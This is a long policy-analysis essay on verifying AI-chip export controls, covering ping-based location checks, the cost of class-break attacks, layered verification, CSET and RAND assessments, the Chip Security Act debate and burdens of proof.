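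AI systems probably help more with code than with physical attacks, because someone still has to open the chip and operate the laboratory equipment. A past lack of reported attacks has therefore probably lost more of its value as evidence of security for a location check's firmware than for a tamper-resistant case. Firmware is also easier to repair. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, suggested at the AViD workshop that cheaper formal verification could do much to eliminate flaws in both software and hardware. Designers would then no longer have to rely on attackers' failures for the parts of a mechanism that are simple enough to prove correct, but they would still have to get the assumptions right, as the seL4 team found.

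## Claims of partial protection and how many breaks they survive

Supporters of chip oversight often claim only partial protection. Avellar and Grunewald write that a check people can evade can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. AI Frontiers makes a similar case for an imperfect location check, which could give investigators an early warning, increase smugglers' risk of detection and reduce the number of chips that get through. One successful attack refutes neither claim, because a check that can be broken can still stop people who lack the time or money to break it.

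This is a serious objection to treating attacks as decisive. If governments need only partial protection, a critic who cites a single break may be refuting a claim that nobody made. But evidence can still count against claims of partial protection, whether the claim is that cheating is now more expensive or that the check catches some proportion of it.

### When an attack pays

An attack usually has a fixed cost, such as months of research to find a flaw, and a further cost for each chip, such as a technician's time. It pays when:

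*F* ÷ *N* + *c* < *g*

Here *F* is the fixed cost, *N* is the number of chips attacked, *c* is the extra cost per chip and *g* is the gain per chip.

Suppose a smuggler gains $10,000 for every chip that reaches China without the location check raising an alarm. (All figures are invented.) One attack requires laboratory work on each chip. It costs $2 million to develop and then $12,000 per chip, so it loses money at any scale, even if researchers have shown ten times that it works.

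A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every device of the same type at little extra cost. For example, one might cost $5 million to develop and then $20 per chip to carry out.

| Number of chips | Cost per chip, laboratory attack | Cost per chip, class break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $32,000 | $50,020 |
| 1,000 | $14,000 | $5,020 |
| 10,000 | $12,200 | $520 |

The class break starts to pay at 502 chips. With 10,000 chips, the smuggler makes a profit of almost $95 million.

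Class breaks undermine one common argument for location checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, an article in favour of the bill, accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It still calls ping-based checks a "powerful, low-cost deterrent to smuggling", particularly for large data centres, where smugglers would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument if smugglers must use the laboratory attack, which costs another $12,000 for every chip. But the fixed cost of a class break is spread over all the chips, so it is lowest per chip for a large data centre and too high for a smuggler with only 100 chips. If the first attacker sells the method for $50,000, though, a buyer can make a profit with six chips.

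Repairs raise the smuggler's cost per chip, because *N* includes only the chips moved before the flaw is fixed. If the manufacturer updated the firmware after 400 chips, the class break would cost $12,520 per chip and the smuggler would lose money. A claim about cost can therefore survive several breaks if each one is expensive to find and soon repaired. But the manufacturer has to notice a break before repairing it, and a chip that passes the check raises no alarm.

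To test a claim about cost, a regulator needs to know more than whether an attack succeeded. The equipment for the October 2025 attacks on attestation cost less than $1,000, but that figure excludes the researchers' time and the cost of repeating the attack on another server. If researchers reported all three, a regulator could estimate both *F* and *c*.

### Testing a claim to catch a share

A claim that a check catches 80 percent of diverted chips already allows for some misses. A regulator could test the claim by having a team secretly divert 20 chips. If the true rate is 80 percent and the trials are independent, the check will miss at least one of the 20 about 99 percent of the time, so one miss is little evidence against the claim. It will miss eight or more only about 3 percent of the time, so by the usual 5 percent standard, it would take eight misses to reject the claim.

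The result applies only to the diversion methods the team used. A smuggler with a class break might get every chip through a check that caught 18 of the 20 test diversions. A claim that a check catches some share of diversions therefore needs a threat model, just as a claim of complete security does.

Real smuggling is harder to use as a test because nobody knows how much of it there is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers sent China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. If a location check had flagged the equivalent of 58,000 H100s over the same period, it would have caught 20 percent of the smuggled total at the low end of the range but less than 4 percent at the high end.

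Trade statistics offer a separate way to test whether location checks reduce smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If chips in Malaysia had to pass location checks and the gap stayed just as wide, that would be evidence against a claim that the checks stop most smuggling by this route. If the gap closed, that would be some evidence for the claim, but supporters would also need to show that the smugglers had not moved to another country.

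### Independent layers and shared weaknesses

Supporters can also answer doubts about one check by adding others. If three independent checks each miss 20 percent of cheating, the proportion that gets past all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Together, the three mediocre checks would miss only 0.8 percent of cheating. This figure assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that cheating that gets past one check is no more likely than other cheating to get past the next.

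Suppose instead that all three checks rely on the secret key in the chip, which a cheat might extract. In 10 percent of cases, the cheat has the key and passes every check. If each check still misses 20 percent of cheating overall, it must miss about 11 percent of the remaining cases. The proportion that gets past all three is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

About 10 percent of cheating now goes undetected, roughly 13 times as much as before. A red team would have to attack all the checks together to discover this, because each check tested alone still misses 20 percent. Adding a fourth check that used the same key could not bring the undetected share below 10 percent.

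The way a regulator combines the checks also matters. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed replies first and arranging a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. This saves money and helps to clear honest owners, but a cheat who passes the timing check is never inspected. If each step catches 80 percent of the cheating it examines, the sequence catches only 64 percent. If inspectors visited every site regardless of the timing results, and their misses were independent of the timing check's, the two checks together would catch 96 percent. Visiting every site would be expensive, but inspecting some at random would catch part of what the timing check misses.

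Smugglers can also deceive inspectors with copied serial numbers, as prosecutors alleged in the Super Micro case. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen quoted a 2024 investigation by The Information that found smugglers doing this when they had notice of an inspection. Inspections are still a useful addition to timed replies, because copying serial numbers does not help a smuggler forge a chip's signature, and extracting the chip's key does not hide a missing server from inspectors.

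Surprise visits would make the deception harder. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification, so that owners have no time to move the evidence. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the argument fits the case Allen described.

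### RAND's six layers

In a 2025 RAND study, Baker and colleagues propose a much larger system for international agreements on AI. It has six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. They call the layers "largely independent" and say that any one of them, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone. The right-hand column below uses problems described in the study to show how one failure might affect several layers.

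| Layer | How it could reveal cheating | Weakness it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | Flaws in hardware or software that the verifier has to trust |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Flaws in the secured computers that analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signs of computing | Flaws in the secured computers that analyse the data |
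| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages or hacking | A small, loyal group, though interception may still work |

The three layers that rely on people are the most obviously connected, because a state could defeat all three at once by confining a violation to a few carefully chosen staff. That would be difficult today because large AI projects involve so many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed, leaving fewer who might reveal a violation.

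The technical layers have common weaknesses too. Baker and colleagues say that many of their mechanisms face "shared challenges", because a verifier has to secure everything from the analysis software down to the hardware. All three technical layers monitor AI chips, so they would miss training spread over thousands of consumer devices. But such training would probably need many accomplices, so the human layers might still detect it. The technical and human layers also support each other. For example, a state needs engineers to tamper with chips, and any of them might report it.

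Each layer has to establish four things: that the owner's declared computing happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared data centres ran nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centres. Extra layers give inspectors more chances to catch a violation, but a cheat needs to get round only one of the four requirements. If a system would detect a false declaration 99 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 percent of the time, a rational cheat would hide a data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by the requirement whose violation it is least likely to detect. A cheat could also combine small violations of several kinds, so they suggest setting the thresholds lower to leave a margin.

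Doubts also add up across the four requirements. Baker and colleagues give 90 percent as an example of the confidence a verifier might accept. If inspectors were 90 percent confident about each requirement, and their doubts were independent, they could be only about 66 percent confident that the owner had met all four.

The study does not show that six layers would bring the miss rate close to zero. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the human layers are. The combined miss rate can't be calculated until someone measures how often each layer fails and how often they fail together.

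### CSET's assessment of location checks

For export controls, the most detailed assessment of partial protection is the September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies.

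CSET used four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET concluded that the best system would probably use ping-based checks supplemented by a few inspections.

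This is good evidence about cost under a wide range of assumptions, but the simulations cover only the smuggling tactics that the researchers chose to model. If a class break let every diverted chip pass the ping-based check, that check would detect nothing, and an inspection that found even one chip would be better value. Inspections were never better value in the simulations, so the simulations cannot have included such a case, and the comparison assumes that ping-based checks keep at least some resistance to attack.

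CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the checks to generate leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the leads would also help officials write more targeted rules. The added costs might deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise called the amount deterred "unknowable".

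The neglected shortcomings that CSET warns about, some of which concern coverage, reduce the net value of location checks. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary by Mark Dalton, notes, citing the full report, that not every chip under export controls has the trusted execution environment that the check would use. CSET also acknowledges that chips can lose their connection. Either problem can leave a chip unchecked without any attack. If a check covered 70 percent of controlled chips and worked perfectly on those, a smuggler could still buy from the other 30 percent.

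Designers also have to decide which part of the chip should sign the replies. According to Dalton, CSET found that signing in software was cheapest but least secure. Signing in hardware was the most secure, but it could not cover chips that customers already have. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. The network would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, so its cost could vary widely.

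Dalton adds that the system would create new targets. Attackers could overload the landmark servers, and giving trusted execution environments a new network connection could expose the data inside them. Remote attestation already involves sending signed reports to distant verifiers, so Dalton goes too far in saying that the connection would defeat the environments' purpose altogether. But any flaw in a firmware update would reach every chip that received it, which can lead to a class break.

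CSET recommends letting companies choose and test their own methods before the Commerce Department decides whether to require a particular one. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Such a trial could supply some of the missing figures, especially if it included secret test diversions.

### How much failure a regulator can tolerate

The harm from smuggling grows roughly with the number of chips smuggled. If smugglers try to send 100,000 chips to China and a check stops 80 percent, only 20,000 arrive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings. Even the strict target in CNAS (2023) allowed for tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, well below what a single AI lab would need.

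In a treaty between rivals, one large violation could matter more than years of compliance, because it could give the violator a strategic advantage over the side that kept to the limits. If a check detects a secret training run 80 percent of the time, the violator has a one-in-five chance of gaining that advantage before anyone notices.

An 80 percent chance of detection might still deter a state that feared the consequences. But a state can wait until it has found an attack that it trusts, so the miss rate for the violations that states actually attempt could be much higher than the average in tests. The gain in the cost model would also differ, because a smuggler gains only the profit on a chip, while a state that expects a decisive military advantage might willingly spend $500 million on an attack.

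Treaty designers therefore tend to assume a more capable opponent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be, but still finds workable ways to verify international agreements. However, detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, face severe political challenges.

Baker and colleagues think that sensors and network taps would best suit the early years of an agreement, when a little undeclared computing might not matter much. This tolerance would shrink as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a check that consistently missed 5 percent of computing could become inadequate.

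A break also has different consequences for smuggling controls than for a treaty. If smugglers defeat a location check, officials can return to customs records and informants while they repair it, though they would lose more chips in the meantime. The parties to a treaty might have to stop the activity they are monitoring. David (in Somerville) writes that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen, but the parties might have to close them again if someone broke those tools.

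### Why a graded claim needs a number

Critics can reply that partial protection is too easy to claim. A developer could truthfully say that a check raises the cost of smuggling a chip if it adds one dollar, or that it catches a share of chips if it catches one in a million. No realistic attack would refute either claim. Herley made the same complaint about measures that merely "improve security".

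Many claims about chip oversight have this weakness. Avellar and Grunewald do not say how much a useful check must raise the cost of evasion, and the Foundation for American Innovation does not say how much smuggling a "powerful" deterrent would prevent. A March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, requires "reliable verification" of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". If researchers broke a company's check the day after deployment, the company could still argue that nothing better had been practicable.

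A claim of partial protection is testable if it includes a number. Suppose designers promise that, for the next year, no shell company will be able to get 1,000 chips past their check for less than $5,000 per chip. This claim covers every attack available to a shell company, so it is refuted if a red team with the same resources gets 1,000 chips through for $300 each, but even a hundred failed attempts would not prove it. The asymmetry between attacks and successful trials therefore applies to partial protection too, when designers specify a minimum cost.

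Designers who claim that a protection stops a certain share of attacks would need to state, before testing, the percentage, the kind of attacker and the number of misses that would count as failure. Otherwise, they could explain away each new miss.

Supporters of the check could put numbers on observable results, such as how many confirmed leads it produces in its first year or how quickly the manufacturer repairs a reported flaw. They may fairly object to doing the same for deterrence. If the amount of deterrence is unknowable, as Feldgoise says, demanding a figure would only encourage guesswork. But a check that produced far fewer leads than its supporters had estimated would have failed at one of the two things CSET expects of it, whatever its effect on deterrence.

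Designers could also protect themselves by promising very little. A promise to catch 1 percent of diverted chips is testable but nearly worthless, so a regulator still has to decide how much protection would justify the cost. Any figure for the cost of an attack also needs an expiry date, because AI systems can make flaws cheaper to find. If AI cut the fixed cost of the class break in the earlier example from $5 million to $500,000, the attack would start to pay at 51 chips instead of 502.

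## How supporters and opponents of chip location checks use demonstrations

Hardly anyone debating the Chip Security Act has quantified how much smuggling a location check should stop. Supporters and opponents mostly argue about whether such checks are "feasible", which can mean buildable, resistant to attack or deployable. Which meaning is used could matter legally, because the bill would make the US Commerce Department require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" as of the day it becomes law.

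### What the bill would require

The bill has changed since eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025. The original version would have required chipmakers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026, and Rehman quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, and would have a year after the bill became law to do so, instead of the 180 days in the 2025 version. The mechanism would have to help show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip.

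The term "chip security mechanism" includes physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware, so a company might be able to comply without new technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply. Two are non-technical, and supporters of the bill describe them in more detail in a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*.

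| Route | What it involves | Must the chip connect to a server? |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | The chip signs a timed reply | Yes |
| On-site audit or inventory | Someone checks the chips at the approved destination | No |
| Company certification | A company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, certifies that it keeps secure control of the chips | No |

Rehman reads the bill as letting Commerce decide which route applies. If that reading is right, a company that would rather admit auditors might still have to use timed replies.

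Companies would also have to tell Commerce whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had been illegally diverted, after having a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped replying could therefore lead to a report. The supporters' fact sheet describes a higher threshold, with companies notifying the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The lower threshold makes it harder for a smuggler to avoid notice by switching the check off, but it creates more work. If 0.1 percent of 10 million chips failed to reply in one round of checks, companies would have 10,000 cases to resolve.

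Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, but it could decide not to. Supporters quote a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it working outside a permitted area. A chip smuggled into Shenzhen would therefore keep working, and the check could only help officials discover that it was missing from Malaysia.

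The committee vote was 42 to 0 (Perlo 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, NBC News). In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to do so, and Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) describes the agreed measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators had kept an alternative to timed replies. The measure had not yet become law, but it had a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

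### Supporters' evidence that the checks are feasible

Supporters often cite the prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. The fact sheet mentions them in support of the bill, and so does *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The prototypes are good evidence that the checks can be built, but not that they resist cheating, since the published accounts describe no attempt to cheat.

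The fact sheet also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The words "to develop" limit the claim to whether the software can be built, but the claim is strong evidence on that point because Nvidia designed the chips and had little reason to help a bill that its own trade association opposed.

In November 2026, Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

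Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but he is well placed to judge a technical answer. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes him as a former particle physicist who has designed several computer chips. The main weakness of his account is that "this" is ambiguous. Nvidia's staff may have meant that they could write the software, that they could run it on every exported chip, or that they could comply with the bill in some other way. The first is about whether the check can be built, and the second is about whether it can be deployed. Under any of these readings, a smuggler might still be able to defeat the check.

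Nvidia's own policy soon provided better evidence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls. In May 2025, Reuters had reported that Nvidia publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale.

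The announcement supports the claim that location checks can be deployed, at least among customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia, because a company is unlikely to require software that it expects to fail at scale. But an announcement is not evidence of deployment, which would include data on how many chips reply, how often the check fails and how many customers refuse. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, and smugglers can divert a chip before anyone installs the software on it.

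Political pressure may explain the timing. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. His change of position strengthens the case that officials need a way to find missing chips, but it is not evidence for or against any particular method.

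Support also came from six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. In a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, which Perlo saw, they predicted that better verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the bill, includes a similar hope that verification mechanisms would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

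These predictions concern deployability, because chipmakers and their customers would more easily accept a mechanism that increased sales. But the letter, as Perlo reports it, includes no trial or sales figures to support them. The companies might also gain business from a tracking requirement, just as chipmakers might lose some. One of the companies, GeoComply, does have relevant experience helping businesses such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting firm FanDuel offer their services only in approved places. Some users of those services presumably try to fake their locations. Success against them would be modest evidence that location checks could catch careless smugglers, but a state that wants thousands of AI chips can spend far more on cheating than an individual viewer or bettor can.

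### Testing the 50-mile claim

In the fact sheet, supporters say that ping-based verification can determine a chip's approximate location within about 50 miles, or 80 km. The earlier distance formula shows how fast a reply would have to be to guarantee this. Rearranged to give the longest acceptable round trip, it becomes:

*t* ≤ 2*d* ÷ *v*

If *d* is 80 km, the limit is about 0.53 milliseconds if the signal might travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, and 0.8 milliseconds if it must go through fibre. A reply that took one millisecond could have come from 150 km away at the higher speed.

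Alpay and Alpay's best result shows how demanding this is. The limit was 79 km, just under 50 miles, when calculated using the speed of light in fibre, but it would have been about 118 km, or 74 miles, using the speed of light in a vacuum.

An honest owner's chip would have to be much closer to the server than 50 miles to pass. In IAPS's example of a message from Moscow to New York, the cable route is roughly one and a half times as long as the straight line. With a similar detour, the chip would have to be within about 36 km of the server to reply through fibre within 0.53 milliseconds, even if no equipment on the way caused any delay. If signing the reply and waiting in queues took 0.2 milliseconds, the limit would be about 22 km. If signing alone took more than 0.53 milliseconds, the chip would fail even with the server in the next room, unless the designers could predict the signing time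 and subtract it.

The largest network in the IAPS and CSET estimates has 500 landmark servers. If each server could confirm that a chip was within 36 km of it, the network would cover at most about 2 million square kilometres, or 1.4 percent of the world's land. That might be enough if the servers stood beside the biggest data centres, but it would not locate chips to within 50 miles wherever a buyer chose to install a few hundred of them.

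Supporters may have meant an estimate based on typical internet delays instead of a guaranteed limit. Network studies suggest that an accuracy of around 50 miles is plausible for such estimates where there are many servers and good connections. But this figure holds for cooperative owners, so a regulator cannot use it to predict how precisely the check would locate a smuggler's chip.

Many export-control cases don't require locating a chip to within 50 miles. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within about 12 milliseconds, it cannot be anywhere in China. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, told Reuters in 2025 that tracking would give a general, country-level location. He thought this would still be far more than the Bureau of Industry and Security had, because officials could separate the chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those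 that deserved investigation. His claim is more modest than the fact sheet's, and the physics supports it better.

Country-level checks need high precision near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the nearest part of China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within roughly 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The difficulty of the check depends on where the chip is supposed to be, which a single figure for precision doesn't show.

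### What the chip industry has shown

In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill as written. They argued that demonstrations in "closed, highly controlled settings" did not reflect the complexity of large-scale deployment. This argument described the prototypes fairly and addressed the right senses of "feasible." The table covers the letter's main technical objections.

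| Objection | Sense of "feasible" | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the technology "at a global deployment scale" | Deployable | Still true, though Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds could produce such evidence |
| It is untested "against adversarial environments" | Resistant | Lucid's planned attacks would test this, but it has published no results |
| Bad actors could circumvent the checks | Resistant | Plausible, but the letter reports no attack on a location check |
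| Many data centres have little or no internet connection | Deployable | A real obstacle to timed replies, but not to audits or certification |
| New security features could slow chips or make them less secure | Deployable | The letter gives no measurements |

The objection about internet connections is logically the strongest of these. A single data centre with no outside connection disproves the claim that timed replies can cover every exported chip, however many H100 demonstrations succeed. Supporters can answer the objection only by proposing another way to check those chips, as the fact sheet does. The associations would then have to show that audits and certification were impractical too.

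They also pointed out that Chinese developers could use restricted chips remotely or by traveling abroad. Even a perfect location check would miss this, because the chips never leave their approved location. This casts doubt on how much the bill would achieve, but not on whether the check is feasible. Commerce announced a separate rule on remote access in November 2026, according to IANS.

The associations instead wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to lead a review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress imposed any requirement. NIST has experience evaluating security technology, and a review that included hostile tests could supply the evidence that the prototypes lack. A review limited to laboratory trials with cooperative owners would have the same weakness the associations saw in the existing demonstrations. In their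 letter, the associations did not propose a deadline or say what result would satisfy them.

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The H100 prototypes refute the claim of infeasibility if it means that nobody can build such a mechanism, but not if it means that the mechanism would fail against smugglers or across the whole fleet. "Potentially" makes the claim even harder to test, since almost any technology might turn out to be infeasible in some sense. "On-chip" also leaves out the audits in the version of the bill that the committee approved three weeks later.

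Some opponents have been less cautious. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, writes that real-time location tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" because chips sit inside complicated infrastructure and tracking them would require many servers, international cooperation and intensive checks. Someone would have to estimate the size of these difficulties before concluding that a system was unworkable. IAPS and CSET have published estimates suggesting that the servers would be affordable, although CSET also found serious shortcomings in location checks.

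Hoefer adds that people can route location pings through intermediaries or disable them "with relative ease". An intermediary may fool a system that estimates location from an internet address, but it does not by itself defeat a check that times the chip's signed reply, because it cannot make the reply arrive sooner than a direct signal could. Disabling the check is easier, but the chip then stops replying, which under the committee's version would eventually lead to a report. Hoefer cites no test of either method against a ping-based check on AI chips.

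### Backdoors and the owner's control

Nvidia has publicly opposed hardware controls mainly on grounds of security and trust. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips, the company said the chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that both were bad ideas. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and anyone who discovers it can use it, whatever its designers intended. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees tracking as part of the same problem, because overseas customers who distrust its chips may buy from someone else.

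The security part of this argument applies poorly to the ping-based checks that supporters describe, because a timed reply does not need hidden access to the chip or a way to turn it off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a Washington think tank's analysis of a draft of the bill, also notes that the draft requires the Commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms do not create exploitable vulnerabilities. Despite that legal duty, new firmware could still contain an accidental flaw, so it would need testing even if everyone agreed that it was not a backdoor.

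Supporters answer the charge by emphasising the owner's control. In the fact sheet, they describe location software as transparent and "controlled by the chip's owner", and quote Nvidia's statement that user-controlled software features are not hardware backdoors. That control reassures honest customers, but it weakens the check when the owner is a smuggler, who can turn the software off and may be able to alter it.

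The designers could let the owner turn the check off but keep the signing key and code out of the owner's reach. A smuggler could then stop the chip from reporting but could not make it sign a false statement, as long as the protection held. The regulator would have to treat a long gap in reports as suspicious, which would put more pressure on honest owners with unreliable connections. This answer to the backdoor objection therefore affects both how well the check resists attack and how practical it is to deploy, and a prototype with a cooperative owner tests neither effect.

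Nvidia's argument about trust is partly about whether customers would accept a location check. They might reject even a perfectly secure one because they dislike being tracked by an American company or expect Washington to demand more later. Supporters say the bill differs from the Clipper chip because location software would need no new hardware, read no private data and use no secret algorithms. These differences are real, but foreign buyers also disliked the Clipper chip because it served the US government, and a location check would serve it too.

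The response to Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds should show how much customers mind being tracked. If many of them switched to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, that would support the industry's warning. Staying with Nvidia would weaken the warning without refuting it, because customers may tolerate tracking only while they have no good alternative. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and scale.

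### Where each side claims too much

Supporters overreach when they treat evidence that someone can build a check as an answer to doubts about whether it would work. Their argument against a further study, in the fact sheet, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia admits that the technology is feasible, and prototypes exist.
2. Nobody needs a feasibility study for technology that is already known to be feasible.
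3. A feasibility study would therefore cause unnecessary delay.

In the first step, "feasible" means buildable. The second step is true only if "feasible" also covers how the checks would perform at scale and against attackers, which is what the associations wanted someone to study. The conclusion does not follow, because the word changes meaning between the steps. A supporter could still oppose a long study by arguing that smuggling does more harm each month than an imperfect check would. That argument would hold even if the prototypes proved nothing about resistance to attack, but it requires an estimate of how much smuggling the check would stop.

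The fact sheet also points out that similar technologies, including GPS, have operated for decades. GPS is a poor example because its signals are cheap to fake. Its long record shows that a system can be deployable worldwide without being resistant to attack.

Opponents overreach when they treat a lack of tests as a sign that the checks would fail. If nobody has attacked a check, that is no evidence either way about its security. Similarly, the fact that nobody has run location checks on every exported chip doesn't show whether they would work at that scale. Supporters call the demand for evidence from global deployment a Catch-22, since nobody can gather it before deployment.

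Opponents would need different evidence to support a claim of infeasibility. To assess deployability, they could measure how much the software slows an H100 or count the controlled chips that have no usable connection, and their members are well placed to do both. To assess resistance, they could commission a red team to attack the check with the resources a shell company would have, then publish the result. Nvidia may already have some of this information from Fleet Intelligence, which it was developing by late 2025, and could publish it without revealing how to evade the software.

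### A stricter bill would need new evidence

Foster plans to go beyond location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and that the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. He had proposed something similar in 2025, to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technically more complex than location verification.

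The H100 prototypes would provide only limited support for a system that requires chips to have a licence to run. They show that a chip can identify itself to a distant server, which a licence check would also need, but not that a chip can refuse to work without a licence or that its owner could not override the refusal. Mistakes would also do more harm. When a location check wrongly flags an honest owner's chip, someone has to investigate, but the same mistake in a licence check could shut down a data centre. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply directly to a licence check, though it has little force against a location check that times a chip's reply.

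## Who has to prove what

Supporters of chip location checks say the industry has not shown that the checks would fail, while opponents say supporters have not shown that the checks would work. Both are right, because hardly anyone has tested the checks against people trying to cheat them or across a large fleet of chips. When evidence is this scarce, the outcome can depend on the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply evidence, and how much, for its view to prevail.

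### The duty to offer evidence and the standard it must meet

A burden of proof combines a duty to offer evidence with a standard the evidence must meet. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has the duty, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person who sues has the duty but only needs to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Two regulators might agree that the designers of the Kuala Lumpur check must offer evidence of its security. Suppose a red team fails to break the check, leaving an 80 percent chance that it is secure. The regulator who requires 75 percent will adopt it, and the one who requires 95 percent will not. They disagree about how much certainty to require, so arguing about who has to prove security would not help them.

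Deciding whether to adopt a check is also different from deciding whether a particular owner has broken the rules. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as finding out "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls, which is a standard for individual cases. Companies would bear much of the duty in those cases. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, stresses that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are.

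The right standard of proof for an individual case depends on what officials will do with the result. In an invented example, smugglers have diverted 1,000 chips out of a million, and a check flags 80 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 800 diverted chips and 999 others, so a flagged chip has about a 44 percent chance of having been diverted. That is ample reason to ask the owner for a video inspection, but not enough to impose a fine.

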